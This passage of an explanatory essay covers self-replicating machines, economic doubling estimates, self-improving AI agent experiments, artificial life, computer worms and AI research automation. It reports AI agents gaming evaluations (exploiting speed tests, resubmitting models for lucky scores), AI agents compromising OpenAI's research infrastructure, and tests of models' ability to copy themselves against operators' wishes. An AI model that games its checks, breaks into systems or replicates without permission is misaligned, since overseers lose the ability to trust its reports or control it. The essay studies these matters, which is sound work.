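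The machines built so far depend heavily on outside help to replicate. Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that engineers had already built simple devices that replicated in highly specialised surroundings. In 2005, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of robotic cubes that assembled another tower like itself. People supplied finished cubes, complete with motors and electronics, at fixed places within its reach. RepRap, a 3D printer whose designs are free to use, can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer.

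Factories have gone further in scale but still depend on people. In 1980, the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced that it would open a plant where robots would make other robots, with about 100 supervisors. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum from the same year (Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), proposed a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate full replication. More than 40 years later, the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is impressive compared with a few years ago, but they are still far from running a steelworks. The only systems that turn raw materials into complete copies of themselves are living things and human industry, if people count as part of it.

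### How fast could a whole economy copy itself?

An economy already makes nearly everything it uses, so treating a whole economy as the replicator avoids having to design a small one. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast the American economy could reproduce its own equipment if machines did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017.

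The method is easiest to see with a single industry that makes everything. For each dollar of yearly output, add up the materials and energy it uses, the equipment that wears out, and the total stock of buildings and machines it needs. If it reinvests everything that is left over,

growth rate = (1 − materials and energy − wear) ÷ stock of buildings and machines

Suppose that each dollar of yearly output requires 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, and that 45 cents of it goes to materials and energy and 10 cents to replacing worn equipment. If the remaining 45 cents is all spent on new buildings and machines, the growth rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75 a year, which doubles the industry in about 11 months.

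Binder does this for 398 sectors at once. He uses government input-output tables, which record what each sector buys from every other, and further tables that record each sector's equipment. He then finds the mix of sectors that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate, after a separate piece of von Neumann's work.

He replaces workers with robots and computers. A robot that costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers depends on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or so in either direction. If factories ran round the clock, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive would raise the doubling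 time from about 11 months to 18.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times, in months, as he makes the assumptions more realistic.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Round the clock, with no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel production need twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
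| Equipment takes a month to start work, and buildings take six | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year before accounting for consumption. At that rate, output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years. This would probably be a singularity in the loose sense, even though the growth is only exponential and the machines don't improve.

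The present economy could not grow that fast at first, because it has the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of output today but 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Binder estimates that after AGI arrived, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate the doubling time of robots in two simpler ways. One compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. The output is worth about half as much, so manufacturers could reproduce both in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

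The other estimate starts from the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. Working day and night at the pace of a very good worker, the robot would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a robot can pay for itself even if no factory is able to build another. For the number of robots to double every five months, new factories would have to be built within weeks, and they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then cut it to about a year because AI would do the planning and design at almost no cost. Their appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the number of industrial robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

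They expect growth to speed up later. In many industries costs fall as total production rises, so they think robots' growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in their number. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, which they take as a sign of what complex replicators might eventually achieve. They also extend the cost trends to the largest number of robots that sunlight on Earth could power. The middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours, and the fastest gives less than a second. Nothing resembling a factory could double in under a second, so the trends must fail at some point. They warn that the calculation leaves out factories and other equipment, which might improve more slowly than robots.

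### How far to trust a one-year doubling

The similar results are not independent evidence, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their comparison of output and equipment, and both studies rely on prices in the existing economy. Both also assume that the hardest step is complete and AI can already do the cognitive work, including planning production, diagnosing faults and controlling robots skilfully. The predicted one-year doubling time therefore applies only after such AI exists, and is no reason to expect that AI soon.

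Input-output tables can also hide a missing part. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so an imported chipmaking machine counts as if American industry had made it. A sector called "machinery" may therefore look able to reproduce itself even though one essential machine comes from a single foreign supplier. This matters less for the world as a whole, which includes the supplier. But a single country, or a group of factories trying to operate alone, could depend on that machine as the lunar factory depends on its vitamin parts.

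Skills can be missing in the same way. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but much less well if the remaining task is repairing chipmaking equipment and only a few thousand people in the world know how.

Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. Iron is plentiful, and mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in its cost have little effect on the growth rate. Copper is a greater constraint. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need to use ore with only about 0.15% copper. Not far below that grade, copper is bound into ordinary rock and takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Aluminium can replace copper in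 most electrical equipment, though it makes motors and cables bulkier. But Binder's ore estimates stop at ten times the present size, which is fewer than four doublings away, so they are much better evidence that rapid growth could last several years than that it could last a decade.

Energy is the more serious limit. Binder estimates that there is enough oil left to double the world's stock of buildings and equipment but not to multiply it by five, and burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Solar power avoids this, but its growth is limited by the energy needed to make the panels. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and a quarter of all solar power goes into making more panels, solar power grows at 25% a year and doubles in 2.8 years. If a panel takes only six months to generate that energy, solar power doubles in 1.4 years.

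Binder's model includes the equipment and electricity needed to make solar panels, though he doesn't calculate payback times directly. With round-the-clock production, his doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18 months if the economy runs on solar power and batteries, at costs projected for 2030, and to 17 months if it runs on nuclear power. Neither figure includes construction delays or extra transmission lines. The table above is more favourable because it represents the whole change of energy supply by doubling the equipment in mining and fuel production. For an economy that gives up fossil fuels, the better estimate is the one in Binder's later article, a doubling time closer to two years than one. Even at that rate, the economy would grow more than ten times as fast as the world economy does now.

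### How much intelligence a replicator needs

A replicator needs less intelligence when its surroundings provide more of what it needs. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an extreme case, a robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Von Neumann's machine does much more, but it always has more parts nearby and can identify each one with a simple test, such as whether the part contracts when stimulated. He admitted that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

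Factory robots also work in prepared surroundings. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than 50 years, but for most of that time they could not see or adapt, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. A replicating factory could run on such machines if nothing unexpected ever happened, because the engineers would have done all the thinking beforehand.

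On the Moon, soil varies from place to place, machines wear out and accidents happen. The NASA team wanted a computer that could handle these problems, but it also considered having people control the factory from Earth or live inside it. People would then supply the general intelligence while the factory copied its own machinery.

Bacteria show that a replicator can work in unprepared surroundings without intelligence. Some find food, repair damage and double in hours without a brain. But evolution fitted them to their conditions over billions of years, and countless bacteria died in the process. Engineers who wanted a replicator with no intelligence would have to anticipate its surroundings almost as well. A more intelligent replicator could work out what to do if a furnace cracked in a way nobody had foreseen or if it ran out of an alloy.

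Self-replicating industry requires broad practical ability, but not ability at everything. Binder's growth rates depend on automating mining, construction, machining, assembly and power generation, and he writes that they do not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. He expects AGI to come first anyway, because an AI that could do every remote job could also learn to operate a robot. This makes AGI a likely route to self-replicating industry, though a collection of narrower systems would also suffice if it covered all the industrial work, which does not include designing better AI.

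## Experiments with programs that improve or copy themselves

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, but programs that copy or improve themselves take few resources to run, and researchers have experimented with both kinds for decades. Good's argument depends mainly on whether an improved program is also better at making the next improvement. Most experiments instead measure how well the program does some task, and in several of them the part that makes the improvements never changes.

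### Learning from self-play

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* compares Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. The program started with only the rules. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win from the current board position. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore how the game might continue, and usually found a better move than the network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves that the search had found. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better moves for the network to learn from.

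After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days and won 89 games out of 100 against a much stronger earlier version, but its progress had slowed by then.

As with self-taught chess programs, each gain provided better practice but left the training procedure unchanged. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well because, unlike nearly all AI research, it has exact rules and a winner in every game. A computer can therefore generate and score as much practice as it needs.

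### Evolving code for an AI developer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs in any field where a computer can score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. An evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new versions, and the next round builds on the best. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in scheduling data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training an AI model.

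Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the gain reached the system that produced it, but it was so small that halving the training time would take 69 such gains. The developers called the gains moderate and wrote that the feedback took months. Faster training also doesn't make the resulting model better at improving code unless the developer uses the saved time to train a better model.

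AlphaEvolve automatically searches for solutions in many fields, but people have to define what counts as success, and that skill is scarce. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never available for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that lets it read, edit and run files. Programmers call this surrounding code a harness. The experiment then repeated four steps:

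1. A search program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent analyses logs of its own attempts at a set of programming problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own harness.
4. The new agent attempts the problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

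After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. The new agent could view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and it made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Keeping the weaker agents helped, because performance fell twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent.

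Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. Its agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the most direct evidence from any of these experiments that one improvement can lead to more, since the main difference between the two versions was whether the improved agents made the modifications. The evidence is still indirect, because the scores measured how well agents fixed other people's programs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this reflected the agents' skill at modifying agents, but a good programmer can have poor ideas about what to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that uses the performance of an agent's descendants to choose which agents to develop.

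The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. The new harness also helped a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the problems with it and 19% with the original harness. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI models went from single-digit scores on SWE-bench to nearly perfect ones in two years. Much of that progress came from training new models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't do.

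### Testing whether the improved agent improves better

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. They work at Weco AI, which develops such agents, so they were testing their own system. The research agent works on problems such as training an accurate predictive model, with a fixed budget for each. A second agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the research agent then scores higher on data it has never seen.

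In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final research agent switched strategy when it got stuck, and it gave the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the complete history. The agent also did well at making a weather-forecasting program more accurate, although none of the problems in the loop involved weather. On a separate set of tasks that involved speeding up code, 32% of its solutions exploited the test instead of giving a real speed-up, compared with 55% for the original agent.

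But the agent doing the rewriting was built by Weco's engineers and stayed the same for all eight days. Only the agent it edited improved. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* relays a complaint that many current systems likewise use a fixed procedure for improvement and can change only the thing being improved. The successful rewrites came at attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They showed no sign of speeding up, and there was little reason to expect it when the same agent made them all.

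Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They took the research agent from attempt 47, gave it the job of rewriting, and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each ran three times for 50 attempts, starting from the same code. The self-improved agent's final score averaged 0.780, and the engineers' agent's averaged 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many attempts. This is the right comparison for Good's argument, but the runs varied too much for three of each to settle anything. Srikanth and colleagues write that a decisive version would be prohibitively expensive.

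An experiment in *RSI-Env* (2026) let an agent change its model as well as its harness. On a test of short factual questions, the agent scored 82% at first and 85% after revising its harness. The revised agent then wrote 48 training examples, trained its own model on them and reached 88%. The updated system therefore continued the improvement, although the original might have managed the same step. Scores on some other tests fell. In the same environment, using a stronger outside system to make the improvements did not consistently give better results. This is weak evidence against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent designer produces proportionately better designs, though a few short runs can't refute it.

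### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A system could get better at the problems it practises on without becoming more capable in general. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six computer games and three self-improving systems. ACE revises a set of written notes, AHE revises its whole harness, and HyperAgents has a component that rewrites the agent's code and can itself be rewritten. The language model stays fixed in all three. Each system practised on one game and then took tests progressively less like its practice. The table gives the number of games, out of six, on which practice raised the score.

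| Test after practising on one game | ACE | AHE | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same puzzles again | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| New puzzles of the same difficulty | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder puzzles | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A different game that uses the same main ability | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Practice usually helped with new and harder puzzles in the same game, but in a different game it helped only half the time. HyperAgents, the system with the most freedom to change how it improves, did worst on the different game. All three systems got better at a minesweeper game after practising on one called Hero, but got worse at Hero after practising on minesweeper. Many of the differences are small, and two of the games had only five test puzzles each, so the exact counts mean little.

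The top row is odd because the systems often did worse on puzzles they had already seen than on new ones. Later revisions may have undone earlier ones. If so, the systems couldn't build on their gains for long.

These results suggest that breadth partly limits this kind of self-improvement. Weco's agent did transfer to weather forecasting, after practising on three families of AI research problems instead of one game. Srikanth and colleagues chose that variety to favour general methods over tricks.

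### AI agents as AI researchers

None of these loops trained a leading AI model from scratch, which takes months and huge amounts of computing power. Other experiments test whether AI agents have the research skills such a loop would need.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and is not a measure of real-world gains in training speed. Comparing models is more informative, and shows very fast progress on a task whose goal is fixed in advance.

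Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could do if trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

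In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and get a score. The other agents could read the result and build on it. For all ten behaviours, a model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the chosen methods also worked on larger models.

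Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had published on these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed methods, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

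These gains made other models behave better without making the agents better researchers. The closest thing to a self-improvement loop was an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the unfinished model's score on a test of the ten behaviours to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scores 72%. A weaker model had done much of one step in making a stronger one, but that step affected the stronger model's behaviour, and nothing suggests that it improved the model's ability to do research.

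The experiments above all had a score to aim for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit to rent chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

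The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

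There were only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the failures are specific enough to be credible, and the team saw most of them again when it repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

They also tried a form of self-improvement. After some trial runs, they gave the logs to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and asked it to fix the agent's harness. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved its harness with a much weaker model, but it used a benchmark to reject bad changes.

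The agents had enough knowledge and programming skill but lacked the judgment to tell when a result is convincing and when to abandon an approach. Even the narrow reading of general intelligence, which requires only competence at every task in AI research, includes this judgment. Anthropic has tried to measure it by finding 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn and asking its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

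### Programs that evolve by copying

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive uses an idea from an older field, artificial life. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces open-ended search to this field, whose researchers try to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution in a computer. Their programs copy themselves, like the machine von Neumann imagined, and copying errors produce variation.

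In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray put one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into the memory of a simulated computer that he called Tierra. The computer made occasional copying errors and flipped random bits. When its memory filled up, the computer deleted programs, usually the oldest first. Ray set no task, so a program could leave more descendants only by copying itself faster or surviving longer.

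Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost the copying routine. These parasites ran the routine in a neighbouring program instead. When parasites became too common, they ran out of hosts and declined. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. One program that needed no host shrank to 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as Ray's original.

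So copying and selection did produce improvement, including tricks Ray had not thought of. He hoped it would also lead to something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, but it did not. In 2003, Russell Standish measured complexity in a version of Tierra that gave short programs no advantage. The programs grew longer but no more complex.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, adds rewards for doing something useful. In an experiment published in 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to start 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could only copy itself. A program that could perform any of nine logical operations earned extra processor time, which let it copy itself faster. The hardest operation, called EQU, checks whether two numbers match at each binary digit and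 needs at least 19 instructions in Avida's language.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU alone, it evolved in none of another 50. The easier operations had provided parts from which evolution could build EQU. In one population, they traced the 111 steps from the ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU, and 18 of those steps had made the program worse at the time. The lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also included changes that lowered performance.

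Both earlier experiments began with a replicator that somebody had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again, with no reward for copying. Most bytes had no meaning in the programming language, so a typical string contained only two or three working instructions.

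In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and quickly took over most of the memory. They could appear even without random mutation, because the strings kept changing one another. However, none appeared in one very simple programming language. The shortest self-copying program the team could write in that language was much longer, which may explain why none arose by chance. After taking over, the programs competed and changed, but their abilities did not keep growing.

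### Copying with cells and with AI models

In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported a physical replicator made of frog cells. Clumps of about 3,000 cells, covered in tiny beating hairs, swim around a dish and push any loose cells into piles. The larger piles grow into new swimming clumps within about five days. Round clumps produced two generations at most. A computer searched simulated shapes and found that a ring with a gap in it would sweep up more cells, and clumps cut to that shape produced up to four generations.

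These clumps, often called xenobots, depend on people to supply loose cells, which already contain nearly all the machinery of life. They pass on no instructions that selection could improve, since the piles of cells they gather form simple round clumps whatever shape the parents had. The better design came from outside the clumps, and the copying stopped when the piles became too small to develop.

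AI models are also programs, and an ordinary computer can copy their files. It would be harder for a model to copy itself without help and against its operators' wishes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the separate skills this would take. In 2025, its researchers reported that the best models did well on many of these skills in simplified settings but not on the hardest versions, and judged that the models were not yet a credible threat. Later that year, the institute reported that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what current ones can do. The tests don't measure whether a model can improve itself.

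### What selection rewarded

Copying and selection did not lead to open-ended improvement in any of these experiments. Programs got better at whatever helped them multiply, which in Tierra often meant getting shorter. In Avida, the hardest of the nine operations evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded, and a program that could perform all nine had no more to learn. Evolution on Earth has gone much further, but it has had billions of years, and living things keep creating new problems for one another. Tierra's parasites did this on a small scale, until the programs ran out of new ways to exploit one another.

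The self-improving agents also depended on rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmark scores to select which changes to build on, much as Avida used extra processor time. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the score, their agents kept working but made little progress on the question.

The two kinds of experiment needed very different numbers of attempts. Each Avida population went through many millions of programs, and fewer than half of the populations found EQU. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with 80 new agents. Avida changed its programs at random, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used a language model that knew a lot about programming and proposed each new feature after looking at what had gone wrong. The model's intelligence made the search far more efficient, but it came from a company's training run, and the self-improvement loop didn't add to it.

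They also ran into different limits. The replicators filled the available memory or used up the loose cells without needing any intelligence. The self-improving agents stopped while much higher scores were still possible, because the experimenters ended the run or because good changes became hard to find.

### What a laboratory loop can measure

A small experiment can show that feedback exists by comparing an improved agent with its predecessor at making further improvements, as the ignition test did. If the improved agent clearly did better, that would support the proportionality thesis for one generation. Chalmers's argument needs this to hold for dozens of generations, and none of these experiments has clearly shown it for even three or four in a row.

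Acceleration is also hard to detect from the usual scores because they have a maximum. An agent that solves 50% of a set of problems can double its score only once, however much it improves. To detect a runaway process, experimenters would need to track a measure with no ceiling, such as the cost of reaching a given result, while the agent took over more of the work. They would also need to record how long each round took, since growth never becomes singular if every round takes the same time. Weco's fixed budgets help because they prevent an agent from looking better just by spending more.

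These experiments are weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Most of the agents could change only the code around a model, so those that stopped improving may have run out of useful changes to that code. A company that trains a new model every few months can change much more. The successes are also weak evidence because experimenters choose problems that a computer can score.

How much this second weakness matters depends on what AI research consists of. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that major new ideas come years apart. If so, the scored experiments are fairly representative of the real work, and the agents are already very good at it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like the ones their agents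 failed to answer. If much of it does, AI systems could become extremely good at scored tasks and still need people to decide what to score.

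## What has been observed outside experiments

Replicators have multiplied outside laboratories for billions of years, whereas AI has noticeably sped up AI research for only a year or two. Researchers can check claims about computer worms against network logs and claims about early bacteria against ancient rocks, but almost everything the public knows about research inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves.

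### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first one to cause widespread trouble on the internet. It exploited faults in two common network programs, guessed weak passwords, and used the trusted links that let people move between computers without logging in again. A new copy was supposed to check whether the machine already had one and shut down if so. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by faking the presence of a copy, so he made about one in seven new copies keep running anyway. Copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use.

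The worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, but this figure was little more than a guess. Nobody measured its doubling time. Growing from one machine to 6,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so if the worm did most of its spreading within half a day, it doubled about once an hour. Programmers at several universities worked through the night to work out how it operated, and within a couple of days they had sent out fixes for the security flaws it exploited.

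Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much simpler and faster. It exploited one fault in Microsoft's database software and was 376 bytes long, about five lines of typing. Because the whole worm fit in a single network packet, an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for an answer. David Moore and colleagues analysed the traffic and found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

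At that rate, Slammer would have reached 75,000 machines, roughly its final total, in under two and a half minutes. But it took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines, because its copies clogged the networks they travelled through. Network operators then blocked the traffic, and administrators restarted their machines and installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

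A more recent worm, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of shared JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the programmer's other packages and released them as new versions. Within days it was in about 500 packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained the worm's code. In November a second version appeared that ran earlier in the installation process, and it exposed stolen secrets in more than 25,000 code repositories. People made this improved version between the outbreaks; the worm didn't improve itself as it spread.

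### Cyanobacteria

The replicators that have changed the planet most had no intelligence. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, and they release oxygen as waste. The early atmosphere contained almost no free oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when it began to build up in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, and it later made animals possible.

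In good conditions, many cyanobacteria double in a day or less. If a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram could keep doubling once a day, its descendants would outweigh the oceans after about 120 days. In fact, cyanobacteria may have produced oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated, because iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed it. Their numbers also depended on scarce nutrients such as phosphorus. A short doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how soon a replicator will transform its surroundings, because it holds only while nothing is in short supply.

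The worms and the bacteria each grew quickly by a method that stayed the same, until they ran short of a resource or met a defence. Slammer ran out of network capacity and then of vulnerable machines. Shai-Hulud depended on a single library, from which a company could delete it. Cyanobacteria have evolved considerably, but they still split water in essentially the way their ancestors did, and nutrients still limit them. A worm that could find a new fault whenever administrators closed an old one would break this pattern, but only because it would improve as well as copy itself.

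### AI systems that copy themselves

No one has publicly documented an AI system copying itself to another computer without permission outside a test, though it could have happened without anyone noticing or announcing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions that AI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, after which OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. This break-in does not establish that the agents copied themselves, because an agent can break into a computer without copying its own model there.

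AI systems are routinely copied with permission. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents started by a researcher can start more agents. This looks a little like replication, but the company limits their number by deciding how many chips they can use.

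Those chips are scarce at OpenAI. In August the company restricted where researchers could run its newest model, Astra. Over the following week, computing power for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%, but experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Unlike a worm, a population of AI systems doing research can't grow by taking over other people's machines unless somebody allows it or it breaks in.

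### How much of its research Anthropic has automated

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and can be traced to Claude. It may be slightly too low, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that ordinary tools generated. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

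The amount of code written is a crude measure of research progress. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't show that Anthropic's next model arrived any sooner.

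In September the company instead published a measure of research tasks, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

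The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

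Claude was therefore judging its own share of the work. Using a separate model as the rater is better than asking the same one twice, but two versions of Claude may well make the same mistakes, and outsiders can't check the ratings without the internal records. Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, also depends on a Claude model to judge which sessions succeeded.

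The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. If many tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it by August. Even if accurate, the share of tasks automated doesn't measure how much the remaining ones matter. If the other 74% include decisions that the rest of the work has to wait for, automating the first 26% might save little time.

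### OpenAI's research intern

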